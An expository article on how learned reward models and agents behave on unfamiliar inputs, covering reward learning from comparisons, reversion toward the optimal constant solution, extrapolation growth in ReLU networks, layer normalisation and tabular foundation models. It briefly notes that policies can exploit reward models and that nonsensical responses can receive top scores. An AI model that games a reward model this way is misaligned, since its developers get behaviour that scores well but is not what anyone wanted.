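# Conservative behaviour of learned reward models and agents under distribution shift

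## Reward models, distribution shift and three meanings of "conservative"

A reward model is a learned function that predicts the reward of an action or response in a given situation. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and robots, and to pick the best of several candidate answers. A reward model's training data cover a limited range of situations. When an input resembles none of them, the model still predicts a reward, and an agent that relies on the prediction still acts. Depending on the prediction, the agent may become cautious or reckless, or behave as before.

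The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. It earns +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A programmer can write that reward function in one line, but nobody knows how to write one for a robot that scrambles an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead learned the reward function from human judgements.

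### How a reward model learns

The simplest data for training a reward model are numerical rewards. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained a reward model for a task using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The agent sees a photograph and either names a class or abstains, a set-up known as selective classification. Naming the correct class gives a reward of +1, naming a wrong one gives −4, and abstaining gives 0. Each training example is a photograph, an action and the resulting reward. The network predicts eleven rewards, one for each class and one for abstaining, and training minimises the average squared difference between predicted and actual reward.

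In mathematics and similar fields, each solution in the data may simply be labelled right (1) or wrong (0). The model then learns to output the probability that a solution is correct. Lambert calls this kind of model an "outcome reward model".

Most reward models for chatbots learn from comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that people can often compare two things more easily and reliably than they can score either one. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game. The contractors needed three to five seconds to pick the better clip.

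To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the points difference between two players predicts who will win. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the recorded choices, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

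The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero. A raw score of 4.2 from this type of reward model has no meaning without another score to compare it with.

### Reward models and policies

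A policy is an agent's rule, learned or computed, for choosing actions. It takes a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. A reward model takes a situation and an action and returns a number. For the thermostat, "heater on below 70°F" is a policy, and "+1 within two degrees of 70°F" is a reward function. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the reward model as learning the "What?" and the policy as learning the "How?". One reason they give for separating the two is that a policy can be good at maximizing a bad reward model or bad at maximizing a good one.

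An agent can use a reward model directly. In the photograph game, it computes all eleven predicted rewards and takes the action with the highest, $\pi(x) = \arg\max_a f(x)_a$. A language model has too many possible responses to score them all, so best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

Developers can also use the reward model only during training. A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its later responses score higher. The usual objective includes a penalty for straying:

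$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the language model before this training. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer together.

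Under direct maximisation or best-of-N sampling, an odd score immediately changes the agent's choice. After reinforcement learning, the policy normally runs without the reward model. Any odd scores will have affected the policy during training, but the policy is a second network with its own response to unusual inputs.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it now receives. The usual formal case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes, so $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$, but the relation between input and label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

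*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes covariate shift from two other kinds of shift. In label shift, the mix of labels changes; for example, dogs become more common but look the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, as would happen to a reward model if raters who used to prefer long answers came to prefer short ones. The same work explains why a model can fail under covariate shift even though the correct answers have not changed. Part of the input may have correlated with the label in the training data only by coincidence. If most of the cats in the training images sat on sofas, the network may have learned to recognise sofas rather than cats.

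A language reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, and either can be unusual. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated the two cases by translating English prompts, English responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

Strange inputs come from policy training as well as from users. In the standard procedure, the reward model learns from responses that the starting policy wrote. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this as covariate shift, in which the distribution of responses moves away from the training data while human preferences stay the same. The KL penalty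 slows this drift. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns of the same problem and advises developers to test a policy with measures other than the reward model used to train it.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that would be very unlikely under the training distribution. This definition has no sharp boundary. If you add noise to a photograph little by little, no particular step takes it out of the distribution. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) raises this problem and proposes instead that a set of images counts as OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. Researchers also measure distance from the training data. For a language reward model, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares the direction of a response's vector at an inner layer of the network with that of the average vector for a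 sample of training examples. These measures can rank two inputs differently by how far out of distribution they are.

The term "OOD" is also used in different ways. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on OOD detection uses it only for inputs whose correct label was absent from training, such as a dinosaur shown to a network trained only on cats and dogs. Under covariate shift, the cartoon cat counts as OOD even though "cat" is an available answer.

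### The optimal constant solution

Suppose a network had to give the same output for every input. The best it could do is the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction that minimises average training loss. Kang and colleagues define it as

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty for predicting $f$ when the label is $y_i$. No input $x$ appears in the formula. The value depends on the labels and on the choice of loss.

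For squared error, the OCS is the mean label. If a network that estimates people's ages from photographs has three training labels, 20, 30 and 70, the mean is 40. Predicting 40 every time gives an average squared error of (400 + 100 + 900)/3 ≈ 467, compared with about 567 for predicting the middle value, 30.

For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the OCS is the set of class frequencies. If 70 of 100 training images show cats and 30 show dogs, the best constant answer is "70% cat, 30% dog", with an average loss of 0.61. An even split has an average loss of 0.69, and "99% cat" has one of 1.39 because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. Likewise, for an outcome reward model, if 60% of the training solutions were correct, the OCS is a 60% probability of being correct.

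A network trained with a Gaussian likelihood loss predicts a bell curve, described by a mean and a variance. Its OCS is the mean and variance of all the labels, which for the three ages are 40 and about 467, giving a standard deviation of nearly 22 years. On a clear photograph, a well-trained network might predict 31 with a standard deviation of 3. The OCS is much vaguer, and the larger standard deviation in the network's output shows this. With squared error, the OCS is also 40, but the output includes no measure of uncertainty.

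A reward model trained on comparisons predicts preferences from the gap between two scores. If it gives everything the same score, every gap is zero and every preference probability is 50%, whether that score is 7 or −7. The best constant prediction is therefore "no preference", and the score that goes with it is arbitrary.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

Writers on this subject call three things conservative. The first is a prediction near the average of the training labels. If the age network predicts 40 for a badly blurred face, the prediction is conservative in this sense whether or not anyone acts on it.

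An action is conservative when the agent chooses a known, moderate reward over one that could be high or very low. Abstaining in the photograph game and a chatbot's "I don't know" both have known, moderate rewards, but whether they are conservative depends on the rewards of the alternatives.

In its third sense, "conservative" describes a design decision. Engineers can make an agent pessimistic by scoring uncertain actions below their estimated value. The full title of *Pessimism's Paradox* includes the phrase "conservative offline training", where the word describes a training method. This kind of caution comes from a chosen rule and does not require that the network's raw predictions tend to drift in any direction.

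A prediction near the average does not guarantee a cautious action. In the photograph game with ten equally common classes, a reward model that returns exactly its OCS on a photograph of pure noise predicts 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so its agent abstains. An ordinary classifier with a cross-entropy loss that also returns exactly its OCS gives each class 10% and abstaining 0%, since no training photograph had "abstain" as its correct label. Its agent names a class and has a 90% chance of losing four points.

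### Two expectations about unfamiliar inputs

The older expectation, which Kang and colleagues call the prevailing belief in their field, is that neural networks fail erratically and confidently on OOD inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* traces OOD detection to the observation that classifiers are often overconfident about images and texts from categories absent from their training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how models can represent their own uncertainty, raises the practical concern that a confident wrong prediction can lead to a harmful decision.

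A contrasting view is that networks fall back on a predictable default. Kang and colleagues propose that this default is the optimal constant solution (OCS) and that predictions revert toward it as inputs become more out-of-distribution (OOD). They call this reversion.

The two views predict very different outputs when the age network is given two different images of television static. Under the older view, it might answer 83 with a standard deviation of 3 for one image and 12 with a standard deviation of 2 for the other. Under reversion, it gives roughly 40, with a standard deviation of about 22, for both.

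A reward model that failed erratically on nonsensical responses would give a few of them very high scores, and an agent seeking the highest score would pick those. Reversion would give them all similar scores. In a model trained on comparisons, where the level of the scores is arbitrary, reversion would appear as shrinking gaps between scores and preference probabilities close to 50%. One network could behave in both ways on different kinds of input, so a test on one kind of shift cannot show how it behaves under others.

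## Proofs about predictions far from the training data

In a Gaussian process, a statistical method for predicting a value from examples, reversion follows directly from a formula. The user chooses a prior mean, which is the value to predict in the absence of data, and a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that gives how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

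$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if the length $\ell$ is small. With prior mean $m$, training inputs $X$ and labels $y$, the prediction at a new input $x$ is

$$\mu(x) = m + k(x,X)\,K^{-1}(y-m)$$

Here $k(x,X)$ lists the kernel values between the new input and each training input, and $K$ is the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs.

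Suppose $\ell = 1$, the prior mean is 0 and there is one noise-free training point with value 5. At distance $d$ from that point the prediction is $5e^{-d^2/2}$, which is about 3.03 at distance 1, 0.68 at distance 2 and 0.06 at distance 3. The standard deviation of the prediction is 0 at the training point and rises to 0.80, 0.99 and almost exactly 1 at the same three distances. Before any data, it is 1 everywhere.

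The prediction returns to the prior mean, which may differ from the mean of the training labels. With the three ages from before (20, 30 and 70) and a prior mean of 0, the model would predict an age of 0 for a face unlike any in its data. If the user first subtracts the average age of 40 from each label, the labels become −20, −10 and 30. The prediction then returns to 0 on the new scale, which corresponds to 40 years, the OCS.

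Reversion also depends on the kernel. With the linear kernel $k(x,x') = xx'$ and a single training point at $x=1$ with value 5, the prediction is $5x$, which reaches 50 at $x=10$ and keeps growing as $x$ increases.

### Kang and colleagues' theory

Nobody chooses a prior mean for an ordinary neural network, so a proof of reversion has to start from how the network trains. Kang and colleagues analyse a simplified network with $L$ layers,

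$$f(x) = W_L\,\phi\big(W_{L-1}\cdots\phi(W_1x)\cdots\big), \qquad \phi(z)=\max(0,z)$$

where the $W_i$ are weight matrices and $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. There are no bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds. The network separates two classes with labels +1 and −1. The training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and no input vector is longer than 1. Training minimises the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$ by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and drives the loss to zero. Each weight matrix stretches a vector by a factor of at most $C_0^{1/L}$, so the whole network stretches its input by at most $C_0$.

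These conditions exclude the photograph game's reward model, which minimises squared error and has eleven outputs. The paper's appendix also covers the logistic loss, which reward models trained on comparisons apply to the difference between two scores.

The OCS for the exponential loss is $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of positive labels. It is 0 for balanced classes and about 0.42 if 70% of the labels are positive. An output near zero therefore counts as reversion only if the classes are balanced. Otherwise, the theory needs a bias term, which Kang and colleagues add at the end.

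Their Proposition 4.1 concerns inputs from the training distribution. Suppose the trained network classifies every training example with margin $\gamma$, meaning $yf(x) \geq \gamma$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average feature norm at any layer $j$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\|f_j(x)\| \;\geq\; \frac{1}{C_0}\left(\gamma - \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{C_1\log m}{N\gamma}\right)\right)$$

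where $N$ is the number of training examples, $m$ is the network's width and $C_1$ is another constant. The subtracted terms shrink as the data grow. The main step of the proof is short. The layers after $j$ can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most $C_0$, so if $C_0=2$, an output of size 1 requires a feature vector of length at least 0.5. A standard generalisation bound then extends the result from the training examples to new inputs from the same distribution. The proposition places no upper limit on the features of OOD inputs.

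Theorem 4.1 is about those inputs. It relies on an earlier result that gradient flow, with these losses, moves towards a network that has small weights and classifies every example with a margin of at least 1. In deep networks, small weights tend to go with low rank, which means each layer responds to only a few directions in its input.

The extreme case is a layer of rank one, such as one that responds only to the first coordinate of its input. The feature vectors (10, 0), (6, 8) and (0, 10) all have length 10, but the layer's outputs for them have magnitudes 10, 6 and 0. If training inputs produce vectors like (10, 0) and OOD inputs produce vectors like (0, 10), the layer's output for the OOD inputs is close to zero.

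The theorem assumes that some smaller network can fit the training data with margin 1, and that the trained network is deeper and wider than that one. It then claims that each layer $j$ has a single direction, with projection $A_j$, such that if OOD features at any layer have an average component of at most $\epsilon$ along that direction, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}|f(x)| \;\lesssim\; C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

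The printed bound would show a collapse only if the residual term after $\epsilon$ became small, but that term tends to 1 as the number of layers grows. With $C_2 = 1$, it is 1.05 for a network of 10 layers and 1.005 for 100 layers. The bound then approaches $C_0(\epsilon+1)$, which is no tighter than the limit of $C_0$ that already holds for every output because no input is longer than 1 and the network stretches its input by at most $C_0$.

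The proof in Appendix D contains a more promising expression one step earlier, $\sqrt{C'^{2/L}\,\tfrac{L+1}{L} - 1}$, where $C'$ is $1/C_2$. With $C'=1$, this would be 0.32 for 10 layers and 0.1 for 100, so it shrinks toward zero with depth. The next step drops the "−1", so the resulting expression no longer shrinks toward zero.

Restoring the "−1" does not repair the proof, because an earlier constant is also wrong. To show that a layer is nearly rank one, the proof compares the total size of its weight matrix (the Frobenius norm) with its strength in its strongest direction (the operator norm). The ratio of the first to the second is 1 for a matrix of rank one and $\sqrt2$ for a matrix with two equally strong directions. Kang and colleagues bound this ratio by building a deep network from a shallower one. Their construction carries the shallow network's output through the extra layers in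 two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, which introduces a factor of $\sqrt2$. The last line of the derivation absorbs that factor into a constant raised to the power $1/L$, which would make it disappear in deep networks, but the factor does not depend on depth. If it stays in, the bound on the ratio tends to $\sqrt2$, so a second direction could be as strong as the main one, and the residual tends to 1 again even with the "−1" restored.

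The proof has two further gaps. It bounds the average ratio over the layers and then applies that bound to each layer separately, but one layer out of 100 can have many strong directions without much effect on the average. The proof also assumes that training reaches the smallest possible weights, but the earlier theorems on gradient flow guarantee only a stationary point, where no small change improves the solution to first order. A much better solution may exist elsewhere.

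Even a corrected theorem would show only that outputs shrink if OOD features don't line up with the directions the layers respond to, not that this condition holds. Kang and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis. They reason that training never adjusts the network to OOD inputs, so there is no particular reason for their features to line up with a narrow set of directions. They support the hypothesis with measurements of feature norms in trained image classifiers, and the mechanism may well be real in those networks.

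### The value that remains when the features vanish

If the features shrink to nothing, a network without bias terms outputs 0. To explain why the fallback should be the OCS, Kang and colleagues add a single bias $b$ to the output. Proposition 4.2 concerns the margin points, the training examples with the smallest value of $yf(x)$. These are the examples closest to being misclassified, like the support vectors of a linear classifier. If training converges in direction, the bias satisfies

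$$\hat b \propto \sum_{k \in \text{margin points}} y_k$$

With seven positive and three negative margin points, the labels add up to +4 and the bias is positive. With five of each, the sum is zero. Kang and colleagues conclude that the bias will approximate the OCS if the margin points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

This condition can fail. Suppose 700 of 1,000 training examples are positive, but the margin points are two positive examples and five negative ones. The OCS is then positive, but the proposition gives a negative bias.

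The result is also weaker than the formula suggests. Because $b$ is a single number, its "direction" is only its sign. In the appendix, the weights and bias grow throughout training, so the proof does not show that the bias approaches 0.42 or any other value.

Another problem with the proof is that it weights every margin point in the sum equally, on the ground that they all have the same loss. The loss, $e^{-y(f(x)+b)}$, now includes the bias, but the definition of a margin point uses only $yf(x)$. With $b=1$, a negative margin point has about 7.4 times the loss of a positive one.

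### Networks whose outputs grow

Other theorems give the opposite result for ReLU networks. These networks divide the input space into a finite number of regions and apply one linear formula, $Vx + a$, to every input $x$ within a region. A straight path away from the training data eventually crosses the last boundary between regions, after which the output changes at a constant rate. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly approach a straight line once the path leaves the range of the training data. The slope of that line can be zero, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

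A network that learns $x^2$ shows how linear extrapolation differs from reversion. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a small ReLU network on samples of $x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 4, and the network's largest error in that range was 0.27. If its output beyond 4 continued in a line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 8, it would reach 64 at $x=10$, where the correct answer is 100. The OCS for evenly spaced samples is the average, about 4.3, so a network that reverted to it would be much further off.

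For a target such as $y=2x$, continuing the line gives exactly the right values. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* reports that networks extrapolated linear functions well across many training settings. According to Rocha and colleagues, this works only if the training inputs are diverse enough.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU classifiers almost always become highly confident far from their training data. When an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, it eventually stays within one region, where each class score is a linear function of $\alpha$. The gap between the leading scores then usually grows with $\alpha$, which makes the prediction more confident. With two classes and a gap of $0.1\alpha$, the classifier gives the leading class a probability of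 73% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.3% at $\alpha=50$. The exception is when the leading scores grow at the same rate, so the gap stays constant.

Images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, because each pixel has a maximum brightness. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a bounded domain rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Confidence could still reach 99%, however, and Hein and colleagues proposed a training method to lower it on inputs far from the data. The method samples points outside the training distribution, searches near each one for the input on which the network is most confident, and trains the network to be less confident there. In their tests, it reduced confidence far from the data without raising the error rate on ordinary inputs. This caution is designed, since an ordinary loss would not have produced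 it.

Both growth results are about ReLU, but many current networks use smoother functions, such as the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU). Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network and found that its output diverged on both sides of the data, although a single GELU is almost linear for large positive inputs and almost zero for large negative ones. One explanation is that a layer contains units with positive weights and units with negative weights, so some units are in their linear range on each side.

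A question far from the training data can also have a knowable answer. Rocha and colleagues tested models on a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that recovered the exact rule could use the training data to determine the answer to 56.3% of the distant queries. Ensembles of deep networks gave confident wrong answers to those queries. Methods that measure uncertainty by distance ranked those queries among the most uncertain, so an agent relying on one would have abstained on answerable questions.

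### Very wide networks as Gaussian processes

A theory of very wide networks puts growth and reversion into the same formula. The theory uses the neural tangent kernel,

$$\Theta(x,x') = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x),\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\big\rangle$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. The kernel measures how much a small training step on $x'$ would change the prediction at $x$. In an infinitely wide network it stays fixed throughout training. As Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, explain, the fully trained network's prediction under squared error, averaged over random starting weights, is then

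$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}y$$

This is the Gaussian process formula with prior mean 0 and $\Theta$ as the kernel, so predictions far from the data depend on how the kernel behaves there. The squared-exponential kernel decays toward zero with distance, whereas the neural tangent kernel of an ordinary ReLU network grows with the norm of the input, as the linear kernel does.

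Ziomek and colleagues use this to prove that outputs can grow without limit. Their Theorem 3.1 covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks with ReLU or any other activation function that satisfies $\phi(\lambda z) = \lambda^n\phi(z)$ for positive $\lambda$ and some $n>0.5$. For such a network there is a finite training set after which

$$\sup_x \big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big| = \infty$$

For any number, some input produces a larger average output. The proof uses training inputs where the angle between any two is less than 90 degrees. The kernel between such inputs is positive and grows with input length. The prediction is a weighted sum of these growing terms, and the terms do not cancel along the direction of at least one training input.

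The theorem shows that a suitable training set exists, but not whether a given training set has the same effect. Ziomek and colleagues add that the condition on the angles would be very unlikely to hold in very high dimensions, because most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular. This is true of random directions but less clearly true of photographs, whose pixel values are never negative before preprocessing, so the angle between any two cannot exceed 90 degrees.

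### Input length and input direction

The theory of reversion and the proofs of growth mostly concern different ways of moving away from the data. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by the same number, so $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$. In a two-class network with a logistic output, for example, doubling every pixel value in an image turns a score of 2 into 4 and raises the confidence from 88% to 98%. The growth theorems concern inputs moved away from the data by this kind of scaling. Kang and colleagues exclude such movement by assuming that no input is longer than 1, so their OOD inputs stay within a bounded region. Within that region, rotating an image, for example, can change the input's direction without making it longer, and the features can then miss the directions to which the layers respond.

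The wide-network formula can itself produce reversion when inputs have bounded length. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that this explains the experiments by Kang and colleagues. When inputs have very many dimensions and modest length, the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant, so a new input has about the same kernel value with every training example.

An idealised calculation shows where this leads. Suppose each of $N$ training inputs has kernel value $a$ with itself and a smaller positive value $c$ with every other training input, and the new input also has value $c$ with all of them. The formula then reduces to

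$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \bar y\,\frac{Nc}{a+(N-1)c}$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean training label. With $N=10$, $a=1$ and $c=0.9$, the prediction is 99% of the mean label. This is reversion to the OCS for squared error, and it happens without anyone centring the labels. If $c$ is only 0.1, ten examples bring the prediction to 53% of the mean, and it takes 1,000 examples to reach 99%. If $c$ is 0, the prediction is 0 however many examples there are. The fallback is therefore close to the average when all inputs share a large common component in the kernel or when the training set is large. Real kernels are less uniform, and an input that resembles some training examples more than others will get a prediction that leans towards their labels.

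### The effect of layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation. The values (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). If the input first passes through a layer without bias terms, doubling the input doesn't change anything after the normalisation. If that layer has bias terms, scaling up the input further has less and less effect as the input becomes very large.

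Ziomek and colleagues prove that one such operation anywhere in the network is enough to stop the growth. Their Theorem 3.2 keeps the activation functions and fully connected layers of Theorem 3.1 and adds at least one layer normalisation. The kernel value of any input with itself then stays below a fixed limit,

$$\Theta(x,x) \leq C \quad\text{for every } x$$

In the proof, $\Theta(x,x)$ is a ratio of two quantities that grow at the same rate with the length of the input, so the growth cancels and the ratio approaches a finite limit. The extended results cover activation functions such as GELU, which behave like ReLU for large inputs.

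Theorem 3.3 uses this limit to bound the predictions. The published formula for the bound is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big| \leq N\sqrt{\frac{C\max|y|}{\lambda}}$$

where $N$ is again the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix $\Theta(X,X)$, which the theorem assumes to be positive. This cannot be correct. The prediction is linear in the labels, so doubling every label doubles it, but the bound grows only by a factor of 1.41. A single training point with label 4 and $\Theta(x,x)=C$ is a direct counterexample. Here $N=1$ and $\lambda=C$, so the formula gives a limit of 2, yet the trained network predicts 4 at the training point. One source of the error is the proof sketch's estimate for the length of the label vector, which for the single label 4 would be $\sqrt4=2$.

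A correct bound follows in a few lines. Write $k$ for the vector $\Theta(x,X)$ and $K$ for the matrix $\Theta(X,X)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|k^\top K^{-1}y| \leq \sqrt{k^\top K^{-1}k}\;\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$$

The variance of a Gaussian process prediction is $\Theta(x,x) - k^\top K^{-1}k$. A variance cannot be negative, so $k^\top K^{-1}k \leq \Theta(x,x) \leq C$. Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ stretches a vector by at most $1/\lambda$, and the squared length of the label vector is at most $N\max|y|^2$, so $y^\top K^{-1}y \leq N\max|y|^2/\lambda$. Together these give

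$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big| \leq \max|y|\,\sqrt{\frac{CN}{\lambda}}$$

For the single point with label 4, the limit is now 4. The main conclusion of Ziomek and colleagues still holds, because the limit is finite and applies at any distance from the data.

The limit can still be very loose. With 10,000 training examples, $C=1$, $\lambda=0.01$ and ages up to 100, it allows predictions of up to 100,000 years. The theorem bounds the average prediction over random starting weights, and a particular trained network's predictions can differ from that average.

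Ziomek and colleagues also show that the guarantee depends on how the network is trained. Proposition 3.4 states that layer normalisation does not guarantee a single bound that holds for every setting of the weights that minimises the training loss. Suppose two features inside a network are equal on every training example. Adding 1,000,000 times their difference to the output leaves every training prediction unchanged, but it shifts the output by 100,000 on a new input where the features differ by 0.1. Gradient descent on the output weights would never reach this solution from an ordinary starting point. Because the features are equal on the training data, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights never grows.

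The difference also appears in networks of ordinary size. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the data, predictions from networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge, while predictions from networks with it soon levelled off. Where the normalisation was placed had little effect.

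Predictions can level off far from the training data without returning to the average. When layer normalisation directly follows the first linear layer, the kernel depends on little more than the angle between two inputs. As an input moves further out in a fixed direction, its prediction therefore settles at a value specific to that direction. That value may be high or low, so distant inputs in different directions can get very different predictions.

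A test on proteins gives some evidence of this. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger ones. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and at most 0 for any constant prediction. Networks with and without layer normalisation both scored about 0.6 on small proteins, but on the larger ones the networks with it scored 0.50 and those without it scored 0.31. The networks without normalisation made more extreme predictions. Because the normalised networks scored above 0, they had not fully reverted to the training average and were still using information from their inputs.

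Transformers, used for language models and most of their reward models, normalise at every layer and usually once more just before the output. Apart from learned scaling factors, this final step gives the vector that reaches the output layer a fixed length, so the weights limit the score a reward model can give any response. A nonsensical response can still receive the highest score within that limit.

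### Tabular foundation models

Some recent models for tabular data are closer to a Gaussian process by design. A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a neural network trained on millions of synthetic datasets. Given a table of labelled examples and unlabelled rows, it predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training. Its predictions approximate those of Bayesian inference under the assumption that the table comes from the same distribution as the synthetic datasets. A PFN therefore has a prior, as a Gaussian process does, but this prior is defined only by the choice of synthetic data.

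A PFN that had learned a squared-exponential Gaussian process perfectly would revert to the prior mean on rows far from the labelled ones. PFNs in practical use are rarely trained on such rows, because the labelled and unlabelled rows in each synthetic dataset come from the same distribution. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) analyse how PFNs behave under a distribution shift and use the results to detect failures.

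The method briefly retrains the last part of the PFN to stay correct on an anchor set of labelled rows from the original distribution while making predictions on a new batch that contradict its earlier ones. If the new batch resembles the original data, these two goals conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is far out of distribution, the adjustments for one goal are nearly perpendicular to those for the other, so the PFN can satisfy both and the anchor loss falls.

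Their main theorem gives a condition for this difference to appear:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_{\text{ID}}] - \mathbb{E}[\lambda_{\text{OOD}}] \;\geq\; T\eta(\gamma - \epsilon B) - O(T^2\eta^2)$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{ID}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{OOD}}$ are the anchor losses after retraining with a familiar batch and a shifted one, respectively. $T$ is the number of retraining steps, $\eta$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the strength of the conflict on familiar data, and $B$ combines several constants. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how far the two adjustments are from perpendicular on the shifted batch, and it approaches zero as the overlap between the old and new distributions disappears. The guarantee requires $\epsilon < \gamma/B$.

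Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities on ten benchmark datasets and found that the condition held on none of them. When they measured the conflict between the adjustments directly, it was stronger on average for familiar batches than for shifted ones in nine of the datasets, so the mechanism seems to operate well outside the range that the theorem covers.

The theorem is about the anchor loss and does not determine what a PFN predicts for a distant row. In their informal argument, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the PFN is less certain about shifted data. A proof of reversion would have to derive that uncertainty and also show that the predictions for different distant rows approach the same average.

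## When an average prediction leads to a cautious action

An agent that takes the action with the highest predicted reward will become cautious on unfamiliar inputs if its predictions for risky actions fall below its prediction for a safe one. Reversion to the OCS can cause this, but only if the OCS for the risky actions is low enough. Kang and colleagues worked through one set of payoffs that meets this condition. Except where a source is cited, the formulas and worked numbers below use elementary algebra to extend their example to other payoffs, other training data and other kinds of reward model.

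### The penalty that makes abstaining the default

Suppose a photograph can belong to any of $K$ equally common classes. Naming the right class earns +1, naming a wrong one costs $c$, and abstaining earns 0. If the training data include the reward of every action for every photograph, each class is right for $1/K$ of the photographs and wrong for the rest. The average reward for naming it, which is the OCS under squared error, is

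$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot 1 + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot(-c) = \frac{1-c(K-1)}{K}$$

The OCS for abstaining is 0. An agent whose predictions have fully reverted will therefore abstain only if the formula gives a negative number, which requires

$$c > \frac{1}{K-1}$$

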